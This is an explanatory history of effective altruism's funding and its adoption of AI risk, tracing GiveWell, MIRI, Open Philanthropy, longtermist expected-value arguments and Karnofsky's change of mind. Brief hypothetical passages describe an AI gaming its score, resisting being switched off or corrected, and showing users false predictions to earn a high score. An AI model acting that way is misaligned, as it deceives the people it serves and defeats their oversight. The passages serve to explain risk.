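# Effective altruism's adoption of AI risk and the history of its funding

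## The communities and institutions involved

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how a given amount of money or work can do the most good. It grew up in the late 2000s around charities that fight poverty and disease. Its followers now name three main causes: global poverty, the suffering of farmed animals, and global catastrophic risk, which includes the danger from advanced AI. Richard Chappell, a University of Miami professor who supports the movement, called the last cause "the most controversial one" in an explainer by the news agency AFP that The Standard carried in October 2026. The movement is small. David Moss estimated in 2019 that it had 2,315 highly engaged members and between 4,700 and 10,000 people in all, according to *History of effective altruism*, an article on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. A few very rich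 donors supply much of the money, so the history of its spending largely concerns a few institutions.

### From the drowning child to GiveWell

In November 1971, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer was writing about East Bengal, now Bangladesh, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had driven at least nine million people from their homes. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that richer nations could relieve nearly all of this suffering but had failed to. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* sets out the essay's principle that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable importance.

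Anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argues that distance makes no moral difference, so a person who accepts this duty has the same duty towards a child dying of a preventable disease on another continent. Almost everyone condemns a passer-by who leaves the child to drown, even though he has harmed nobody, and this is a problem for the common reply that morality forbids harming strangers but does not require helping them.

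Singer argued that people should give but left open where. In the mid-2000s, eight friends who worked in finance tried to answer that question in their spare time and found that charities published little about whether their work did any good. They asked private foundations to share what they knew, but the foundations refused. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs in 2007, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and founded GiveWell to continue the search. GiveWell assessed charities by their results, while most ratings at the time focused on overheads and executive pay. It could draw on randomised trials that development economists had been running since the 1990s.

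Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, calculated that the Fred Hollows Foundation, a charity that treats blindness, could cure one person for about £24. If he lived like a student on a professor's pay, he could give about £1 million over his career, enough for some 42,000 cures. In November 2009 he launched Giving What We Can with William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, and Bernadette Young, to find people who would promise to give away at least 10 percent of their income.

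In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd quietly started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, and the two groups soon wanted a single charity that could employ staff. Seventeen people voted on its name and chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism* dates the vote to 5 December 2011. The founders did not intend the Centre to be public-facing, but the whole movement came to be called effective altruism.

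### The rationalists, MIRI and AI risk

The rationalist community formed separately, online, around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the group blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members try to reason more carefully, often in explicit probabilities, and many share Yudkowsky's fear of what AI could do. According to MIRI, the institute he co-founded, he spent 2006 to 2012 writing the posts that led to LessWrong. The EA Forum article places the community's start in the early 2000s, which seems several years too early.

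The two movements have long shared members. The first effective altruism survey, in 2014, included 813 people who identified themselves as effective altruists. Most of those who gave money favoured GiveWell's recommended health charities, but MIRI came fourth among all recipients.

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000 (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013, and at first it aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. Within three years Yudkowsky had concluded that nobody knew how to give such a machine humane values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved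 it.

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe through misuse, accident or loss of human control, and AI safety is the research and policy work meant to reduce it. Loss of control, the least familiar of these, can begin with a badly specified goal. Suppose a hospital trains a scheduling system to shorten its waiting list and scores it by the number of names on the list. Treating patients faster lowers the number, but so does cancelling referrals or rejecting every form with a spelling mistake. If those routes are easier, training will favour them, because the score counts only names. Staff who notice can rewrite the score or switch the system off. The worry is that a far more capable system could prevent them from doing either, as another way to keep the number low. At the extreme lies existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of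 humanity's potential. People disagree widely about how likely that is. MIRI regards extinction as the default outcome of current development, while AFP reported that many in the Trump administration consider such fears unfounded.

### Oxford and the funders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005 for an initial term of three years. Its researchers came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics, and studied subjects including human extinction, the control of advanced AI and the moral claims of future generations. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) and Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice* (2020) while working there. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy barred the institute from hiring or raising money from 2020, and it closed on 16 April 2024.

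Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. In *Our Story*, they trace their approach to a conversation with Karnofsky about iodine deficiency, a leading cause of intellectual disability that adding a little iodine to salt prevents. The foundation has no staff of its own, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes, so someone else has to find its grants.

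That someone is an organisation that has had four names. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* gives the sequence:

- GiveWell Labs, from 2011, a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures to look beyond proven health charities
- the Open Philanthropy Project, from 2014 (in August, according to EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy*)
- Open Philanthropy, from late 2019
- Coefficient Giving, from November 2025

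Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, separated from GiveWell in June 2017. Karnofsky went with it and, having changed his mind about AI, came to oversee its AI grants. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) describes the organisation as having been "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history. It changed its name as part of an effort to advise other rich donors too. The two organisations still share board members. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld, who runs GiveWell, sits on Coefficient Giving's, according to GiveWell (2017, since updated).

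Open Philanthropy's staff compare cause areas, whole problems such as malaria or AI risk, before looking for grants within them. They judge each area by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, neglectedness is how little money others already spend on it, and tractability is how much more progress extra money could bring. Coefficient Giving (2025), which announced Open Philanthropy's new name, used lead poisoning as an example. Lead causes around a million deaths a year, but philanthropists were spending only $10 million to $15 million a year on it, under 1 percent of what went to tuberculosis or malaria. After Bangladesh's food regulator acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by about 30 percent.

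AI risk easily meets the first two tests if one accepts the danger at all. It differs from lead on the third. A blood test can show whether a lead grant worked, but no instrument can measure the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened. For such causes, Coefficient Giving says it relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. These methods depend mostly on judgement, so it matters a good deal who is judging.

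### How to read a funding figure

Dollar figures for this kind of giving circulate freely, and two figures that look comparable often count different things.

In its first year, Giving What We Can had 64 members, who together pledged $21 million. That is about $330,000 each, which makes sense only as a share of decades of future salary. Moskovitz and Tuna have likewise committed to spend the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, without specifying a dollar amount. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving reported that it had already helped them give over $4 billion.

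Committed money falls in between: the donor has settled on a recipient and an amount but may pay over several years. Open Philanthropy lists a Good Ventures grant of $20 million "over four years" to the Lead Exposure Action Fund. If the whole sum is recorded in the year of the award, funding appears to spike and then drop for three years. Gifts of shares are even harder to record, because their value isn't fixed until someone sells them. On the day the AI company Anthropic listed, its shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A donation valued at the opening price would have been worth about 13 percent less at the close.

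Published grant lists are also incomplete. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* explains that the organisation published almost all its grants but withheld some for the grantee's safety or privacy, or because the grantee worked on a contentious political issue and publicity could help its opponents. The last reason matters for AI because much of the spending goes to policy work, but outsiders cannot tell how much spending is left out on those grounds. Since 2023 most pages about grants to individuals have omitted the person's name. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that entries can appear months after the grant and that some combine several grants. Because of the delay, a total for the most recent year is almost always too low. Since November 2025 each of Coefficient Giving's funds has kept its own list in place of the old central database,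 so calculating a total across causes now requires combining the separate lists.

Double counting, by contrast, inflates the total. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy each have a grants database, and both list the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended to Good Ventures, so adding the two counts most of the money twice. Money can also be counted twice when one funder gives to another. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $150 million to other grantmakers, including the Gates Foundation, to pass on to recipients they chose. That money appears in Open Philanthropy's grants and can appear again in the other grantmakers' grants. The safe method is to count at one point in the chain, either where money leaves the original donor or where it reaches the people who do the work, and to say which.

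Moskovitz and Tuna put Good Ventures' giving at more than $5 billion, while Coefficient Giving puts its own total at "over $4 billion". The difference between these figures is not meaningful, because both are rounded, they may date from different months, and the first counts what a foundation has paid while the second counts what an adviser has directed. The EA Forum article reports that 34.3 percent of effective altruist funding in 2022 went to "longtermism and existential risk". Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Funding in this category also pays for work on engineered pandemics, so the share that went to AI was smaller.

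### Timeline, 2000 to 2026

- July 2000: Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI.
- 2005: Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- 2007: Karnofsky and Hassenfeld start GiveWell.
- November 2009: Ord, MacAskill and Young launch Giving What We Can.
- 2011: Moskovitz and Tuna start Good Ventures, and GiveWell Labs begins.
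- August 2014: GiveWell Labs becomes the Open Philanthropy Project.
- 2015: The Open Philanthropy Project begins to fund AI safety, by Coefficient Giving's account.
- Late 2022: FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried, goes bankrupt.
- April 2024: The Future of Humanity Institute closes.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- November 2026: Anthropic lists its shares on the Nasdaq exchange.

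## The argument that made the far future a cause area

GiveWell's recommended charities help people who are alive now. In the 2000s and 2010s, a small group of philosophers, several of them at Oxford, developed an argument for giving priority to everyone who might live later, and therefore to preventing human extinction. Many effective altruists came to AI risk through this argument.

### The size of the future

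In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people think the opposite. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and only the second war would leave nobody to live in that time.

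Bostrom published *Astronomical Waste* in 2003, two years before he founded the Future of Humanity Institute. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom concluded that safety still matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction rather than the loss from delay. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* suggests calling the loss from extinction "astronomical stakes".

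Ten years later, Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, made the case without leaving Earth. The sum uses expected value, which multiplies each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

- One billion people living on Earth for one billion years makes 10¹⁸ years of human life.
- At about 100 years per life, that is 10¹⁶ lives.
- One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸.
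- Reducing the risk of extinction by that much is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ expected lives, or a hundred million.

Bostrom drew from this a rule of thumb he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He stated the three moral assumptions behind the calculation: that lives usually have positive value, that their value adds up, and that it makes no difference when a person lives or whether that person already exists. The opening of 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* argues more simply, without arithmetic, that a civilisation can solve its other problems only if it survives.

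### Beckstead's thesis and a new word

Nick Beckstead, an effective altruism insider, examined those moral assumptions in his doctoral thesis at Rutgers University. In *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, Muehlhauser (2013) introduced him as a former research director of Giving What We Can and summer analyst at GiveWell who sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The argument in Beckstead (2013), *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, runs as follows. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, so the expected value of the future is astronomically great. Some things people could do now would change its course by more than a ridiculously small amount. What matters most, from a global perspective, is therefore to do what is best for that course. The step from a long future to a valuable one depends on four principles:

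- Period independence: how much one century adds to the value of history does not depend on what happens in other centuries. Suppose governments decide to build an asteroid defence for the sake of future generations, then learn that a vast and happy civilisation once lived elsewhere in the universe. Beckstead thought it would be unreasonable to care less about the defence because of this news.
- Additionality: a century in which people live good lives is better than an empty one.
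- Temporal impartiality: a child who steps on broken glass 110 years from now is hurt as badly as one who steps on it in ten years. With a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the earlier injury would count as more than a hundred times worse.
- Risk neutrality: an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

Beckstead then made a cautious estimate of how long humanity might last. He gave it at least a 1 percent chance of lasting a billion years and, if it did, at least a 1 percent chance of settling other stars and lasting 100 trillion. Together, these figures give an expected future of ten billion years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would add 10,000 expected years. He valued that a hundred times as much as making the present century go twice as well, leaving aside any long-term effects of the better century. He did not adopt Bostrom's rule, however, because a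 small but permanent improvement in society's values might be easier to achieve than preventing a catastrophe.

The argument depends heavily on the four principles. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, a plan for the thesis, Beckstead wrote that if one relaxes his assumptions significantly, the far future matters much less and causes such as health in developing countries become more pressing.

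None of these writers had a name for the view. Its supporters called themselves "people interested in x-risk reduction", which was clumsy and made many listeners think only of extinction. The phrase also didn't distinguish them from people who wanted to prevent a catastrophe purely for the sake of those alive today. In October 2017 MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism". He first defined it as the view that long-run effects are the most important thing about any action. He later called that view "strong longtermism" and kept "longtermism" for the milder claim that the long-run future is one key priority among others, partly because he expected more people to accept it. His book for general readers, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), defends the milder claim from three premises: future people matter morally, there may be very many of them, and people today can make their lives better.

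### Bednets and AI safety

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) claimed that in the most important decisions, the best options overall are close to the best for the far future, and most of their benefit comes in the far future. Their benchmark for testing this was insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

The effects of most actions fade with time, but extinction is permanent. Greaves and MacAskill therefore looked for spending that could keep the world out of a bad state it could never leave. A takeover by a superintelligent AI, or by a dictator who used one to stay in power, would also be such a state, even if trillions of people or machines lived under it. Greaves and MacAskill estimated the value of three kinds of spending using three guesses about how many people the future will hold. The lowest guess assumes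 that humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species.

| Lives saved (or equivalent) per $100 | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the lowest guess, only AI beats bednets, but the AI row has the weakest evidence. The asteroid row uses published estimates of the chance of an impact (1 in 150 million over the next century) and the cost of finding the remaining asteroids (at most $1.2 billion). For AI, Greaves and MacAskill acknowledged that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They assumed at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and supposed that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 percent of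 such catastrophes.

The same estimate can be written in terms of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Effective altruists often define the three so that they multiply into good done per dollar:

- Importance is the good done for each 1 percent of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1 percent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar brings.

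Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages. At the lowest guess of 10¹⁴ lives, a 0.1 percent chance of losing them is an expected loss of 10¹¹ lives, so solving 1 percent of the problem is worth a billion lives. On neglectedness, Greaves and MacAskill knew of only one major foundation that made AI risk a key focus, Open Philanthropy, which had applied its own version of the three tests to AI in 2016. It was spending under $30 million a year on the cause. If that stands in for the whole field, $300,000 raises resources by 1 percent. In a field with $3 billion, the same increase would cost $30 million.

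This is why AI scored so well on importance and neglectedness. Academic research was also thin. In 2012, Bostrom found fewer papers on human extinction than on dung beetles. One reason he gave for the neglect was that everyone benefits from a lower risk of extinction, including people who are not yet born and cannot pay, so no country or company captures more than a small share of the gain.

The tractability figure rests on a guess that an extra $1 billion would solve 1 percent of the problem. An extra $1 billion is about 3,300 percent more than the starting budget of $30 million, so each 1 percent of extra resources would solve about 0.0003 percent of the problem. Multiplying the three factors gives one life per dollar, or the 100 lives per $100 in the table. The $30 million doesn't affect the result, because a larger starting budget would make the field look less neglected and more tractable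 by the same factor. Neglectedness is useful only if the first money in a field does more good than later money. Greaves and MacAskill relied on this assumption, and said they weren't sure their conclusion would hold in a world that already spent a tenth of its income on the long run.

### Very small probabilities

In the thought experiment philosophers call Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises to bring back a fortune tomorrow. The passer-by is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But the stranger can keep raising his offer, and unless the passer-by's doubt grows as fast as the promised sum, handing over the wallet will eventually have the higher expected value. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the general willingness to give up a sure good for a minute chance of an enormous one.

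Greaves and MacAskill illustrated the worry with a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it would almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people would die. Karnofsky rejected arguments of this kind when he first considered AI risk.

Refusing the gamble also leads to a problem. Most people would trade a certain benefit for a gamble with a slightly lower chance of success and a far larger prize. After enough such trades, the chance of winning is close to zero, although each trade looked like an improvement. Anyone who wants to stop must at some point turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because of a tiny drop in probability. Beckstead admitted that he had no solution and recommended that people go on "tastefully" using their inconsistent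 principles.

Greaves and MacAskill also questioned whether the probabilities are so small. On their estimate, spending $1 billion on AI safety reduces the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. People already take precautions against much smaller risks, such as wearing a helmet for a 35-mile cycle ride that carries a one-in-a-million chance of death. This is a fair reply for a government or a large foundation. For one donor giving $10,000, the same estimate gives a reduction of one in ten billion, and they conceded that the answer is less clear in that case. They also say little about the difference in evidence between the two figures. Accident records support the cycling figure, whereas the AI figure comes from judgement. If that judgement is far too optimistic, the spending could be a case of Pascal's mugging rather than a reasonable precaution.

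### Effects that nobody can foresee

A bednet saves a child who may have children of her own, and nobody can predict what her descendants will do in a thousand years. The long-term effects of almost every action are just as hard to predict, so perhaps nobody can improve the far future on purpose. Greaves wrote in *The Case for Longtermism* that she considered this practical difficulty the most serious objection.

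The best reply to the objection that the far future is too hard to predict comes from work on asteroids. By 2012 NASA had spent $71 million tracking over 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Nobody needs to predict what the year 3000 will be like to know that an impact that killed everyone would still matter then. The objection does not apply to extinction risks to the extent that people understand how to reduce them.

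AI is a harder case than asteroids, because it isn't always clear whether an action raises or lowers the risk. A grant for research that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably might prevent an accident, but it might also make the systems more profitable and bring dangerous ones sooner. No one has measured how likely either outcome is.

Greaves and MacAskill responded by asking how pessimistic a person would have to be to favour bednets over AI spending. Bednets do more good per dollar if, for example, the future holds only 10¹⁴ people, the risk from AI is 0.001 percent, and $1 billion removes only 0.001 percent of that risk. They called this combination unreasonable but accepted that others disagree. Some philosophers think a person with so little evidence should hold a range of probabilities rather than one number, and Greaves and MacAskill were less confident that every reasonable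 range would favour AI. They added that ignorance can be a reason to fund research into which interventions work, although such research helps only if later donors act on the results.

The EA Forum post *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet* looks for interventions that are promising, practical and new since the word longtermism appeared in 2017, and finds none. The test is rather harsh, because requiring novelty excludes work on AI, asteroids and pandemics that began earlier. But the result suggests that longtermism has mostly given people another reason to fund a short list of existing projects. This fits the distinction Greaves and Tarsney (2023) draw in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* between the standard case, which concerns a few risks and a few decisions, and the more ambitious idea that the far future should settle nearly every choice.

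### Thorstad's model

The philosopher David Thorstad, who edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Hilary Greaves and Jacob Barrett, accepts much of the moral framework but disputes the arithmetic. His series of posts *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* begins with Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives. Thorstad argues that Bostrom counts the value of the whole future as the benefit of surviving one danger, even though humanity would still have to survive all the later ones.

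A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *v* be the value of a century that humanity survives and *r* the risk of extinction in each century, which stays the same for ever. Humanity has a chance of 1 − *r* of surviving this century, (1 − *r*)² of surviving the next one too, and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum of this series:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

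AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports Toby Ord's estimate that the risk of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is one in six. If the risk stayed that high every century, the expected value of the future would equal that of only five centuries.

If people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of everything after it. The gain is therefore *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, or *f* × *v*. A 1 percent relative cut in the risk is worth 1 percent of the value of one century, and even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century.

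Bostrom's assumptions imply a billion lives per century. If the risk is one in six, cutting it by one millionth of a percentage point removes a fraction 6 × 10⁻⁸ of it, which is worth 60 lives in the model instead of Bostrom's hundred million. The model also undermines the idea that a higher risk makes prevention more valuable, because a high risk that never ends leaves less of a future to save.

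Longtermists reply that the risk will not stay constant. Ord believes humanity is passing through a uniquely dangerous period, which began when it acquired weapons that could destroy it. Bostrom gave three reasons to expect safety afterwards. Settlements in space would survive a disaster on one planet, there would be fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and a mature civilisation would have superintelligent help in foreseeing threats.

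If the risk falls to a lower level *q* after this century, the gain becomes *f* × *r* × *v*/*q*, which can be huge. It comes close to Bostrom's hundred million lives only if the risk drops to about one in ten million per century and stays there. If the risk drops only to one in 10,000, the gain is 100,000 lives, a thousandth of his figure but still a lot for so small a change. If the dangerous period lasted ten centuries, with a one-in-six risk in each, humanity would have only about a one-in-five chance of surviving the nine after this one.

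Nobody has good evidence for a value of *q*. Bostrom's reasons are plausible, but the last depends on building a superintelligence that stays on humanity's side. Colonies would offer little protection against a hostile one that could follow people into space. AI is unusual in this argument because a civilisation that survives the arrival of advanced AI might gain the means to remove its other risks, while avoiding an asteroid would leave those risks unchanged.

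### People alive now

People who reject the argument about future generations can still worry about AI. In 2003 Bostrom considered the view that only existing people matter. On that view, he wrote, extinction would take around 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He called that a very large disaster, though on the same broad scale as poverty, hunger and disease, which would make preventing it one important cause among several.

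How work on AI risk ranks against other causes depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Greaves and MacAskill's figures allow a rough comparison that counts only the eight billion people alive today. If the risk is 0.1 percent, spending $1 billion saves 80,000 expected lives at $12,500 each, about three times the price of saving a life with bednets. If the risk is 5 percent, the same money saves four million expected lives at $250 each. The break-even point is a risk of about 0.3 percent. They cite a survey of 352 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5 percent, so a donor who trusts that answer can prefer work on AI risk to bednets without accepting longtermism. These figures depend on a guess that $1 billion would prevent 1 percent of catastrophes. If it prevented only a hundredth as many, bednets would save lives for less money even at a 5 percent risk.

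This case also depends on timing. Most of today's adults would die before a catastrophe in 2100, whereas one in the next twenty years would kill nearly everyone now living. The case has grown stronger as people have come to expect powerful AI sooner, without any change in moral philosophy.

If only existing people count, speed also matters again. Bostrom pointed out that advanced technology might cure ageing or greatly extend life, and that people who die before it arrives would miss the benefit. Someone who values all future lives should always choose safety over speed, because the loss from a delay is so small by comparison, but someone who cares only about existing people has to weigh the danger of hurrying against the deaths during the wait.

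## How effective altruists came to take AI risk seriously

Holden Karnofsky first heard the case for worrying about AI in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, and he rejected it for most of the next decade. His is the best-documented change of mind on the subject, because he published his objections while he held them and explained in 2016 why he had given them up. By then his staff were choosing grants for Good Ventures, so his views affected how a good deal of money was spent.

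### Early doubts

People in the circle around Overcoming Bias, including Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, introduced Karnofsky to the subject through Yudkowsky's ideas and Bostrom's argument about the far future. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recalled finding these ideas fascinating. He accepted that very powerful AI was possible and that nothing guaranteed it would share human goals. But he felt unqualified to judge the details, so he looked at who else believed them. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and many people he spoke to thought its ideas silly. He assumed that good counterarguments existed, even though he didn't know what they were.

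GiveWell's followers kept asking about the institute, and Karnofsky answered in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He still did not think the institute was a good place to donate.

Karnofsky explained in the comments under the post that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. But he refused to act on a story with no serious empirical grounding merely because the imagined stakes were huge. This was his version of Pascal's mugging, which concerns the quality of the evidence more than the size of the probability. Nick Beckstead, whose thesis on the far future appeared three years later, replied that someone can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it exceeds some minimum. For instance, nobody knows how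 the copper market will look in thirty years, but the chance that it will be doing very well is surely at least one in a thousand. Karnofsky answered that he couldn't set even a minimum for the institute's chance of success.

### The 2012 critique

In 2011 Karnofsky began to study the institute more closely, mostly in his own time. GiveWell was planning GiveWell Labs, which could consider charities without a proven record, and more donors were asking him about AI. He debated the matter with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. In their exchange (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011), Tallinn hoped for research on safety devices such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it began to behave abnormally. Karnofsky compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

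The next year, Karnofsky (2012) made his full case publicly in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute expected someone to build an artificial general intelligence, by which it meant a computer far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It thought such a machine would pursue whatever goal its makers had given it, and that nobody would be able to stop it. The institute therefore wanted to work out in advance how to specify a "Friendly" goal, meaning one compatible with human values. Karnofsky raised three objections to this plan.

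The first was that it would probably fail even if the institute did its work well. He imagined a design that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked and found sound. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if the institute switched the machine on. He thought complicated plans usually go wrong when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes.

The second objection, which became the best known, was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps compares possible routes, gives each a score and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky described the two kinds of program as sharing a first step:

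- Both calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity, using the data they have.
- A tool then displays that action, with its likely consequences and the alternatives.
- An agent carries the action out.

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the part that acts. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software worked, or could work, as a tool, and expected the same of advanced AI. People could then use a very intelligent tool to study how to build a safe agent, which would make the institute's earlier theory unnecessary. He argued that by concentrating on agents, the institute was promoting the more dangerous design.

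His third objection was that AI would develop in ways that made the idea of "Friendly" goals irrelevant or meaningless, which he also considered more than 90 percent likely.

Karnofsky also doubted that the institute was competent. He had seen few impressive endorsements of it. Its supporters pointed to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had heard both men speak and thought they disagreed with its central claims. The institute's staff seemed to him to believe they were unusually rational without having achieved anything that showed it, and he thought they avoided tests that might prove them wrong. In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of its $541,080 budget for the year.

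Supporters of the Singularity Institute often told Karnofsky that its goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He rejected this argument, as he had in 2010, and noted that Yudkowsky and Vassar rejected it too. He still considered existential risk a promising cause and put it on GiveWell Labs' agenda. He advised donors who cared about it to set money aside for other organisations, since he thought withholding money from the institute would help its mission more than donating would.

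### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft and agreed with much of the criticism of its management. He replied that two former employees had committed the theft, that the institute had won court judgments ordering them to repay the money, and that at least three staff members now checked the accounts regularly. He admitted that the institute hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements. He denied that its case rested on a tiny probability, and he thought reforming an existing organisation would be easier than starting a new one.

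In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) answered the point about tools, arguing that "just make suggestions" sounds safe and simple in English but is less simple to write as a program. The program still has to model the world, work out what the user wants, search an enormous number of plans and explain the one it chose. The explanation alone is a serious difficulty. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn, its real reason is a tree of billions of possible positions, which no person can check. If designers score the system's explanations by how good the outcomes are, it might show the user a false prediction because acting on it leads to a high-scoring result. Designing a safe tool would therefore need much the same specialists as designing a safe agent.

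Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software, noting that a car adjusts its fuel mix without asking the driver and that trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds. In response to the complaint that the institute had never discussed tools, he listed prominent AI researchers and writers who had thought about the dangers of AI, including John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Isaac Asimov, and pointed out that none of them had proposed tools as the obvious answer.

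The debate left one practical disagreement open. Muehlhauser argued that agents are more powerful than tools and therefore more profitable, so even if six teams cautiously build tools, the seventh may build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this argument, writing that a team reckless enough to do that would not slow down to apply the institute's theory either, so the sensible precaution was to stop such people from launching dangerous systems. Events have since supported Muehlhauser's view of the incentives, as AI companies that first sold chatbots later let the same kind of model run code and operate websites. It is still unclear whether theory worked out beforehand would restrain a careless developer.

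### What changed between 2012 and 2015

GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013, and Karnofsky began to meet more people who worked in AI. He learned from them that most of their colleagues had no particular argument against the institute but either weren't interested or were afraid of looking unserious. He started a short investigation of AI risk in January 2014, and in June he wrote that his best guess was that there was a "lack of action despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now."

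Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that year. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it made the institute's old arguments more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it attracted a great deal of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the difficulty of giving a machine goals that match human values. Karnofsky read the criticisms of the book and found none of them convincing. Nobody in the field was using his distinction between tools and agents, so he stopped believing that the distinction explained AI researchers' earlier silence.

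Karnofsky paused the investigation when he heard of a conference on AI risk, held in Puerto Rico in early 2015, and his organisation sent representatives. They reported no hidden rebuttal to the arguments for AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter afterwards. Karnofsky thought its wording too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's book, but he concluded that he had been wrong to guess that strong unstated counterarguments existed. He decided that the AI field had no experts on this question, and he knew of nobody who had thought about it more than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

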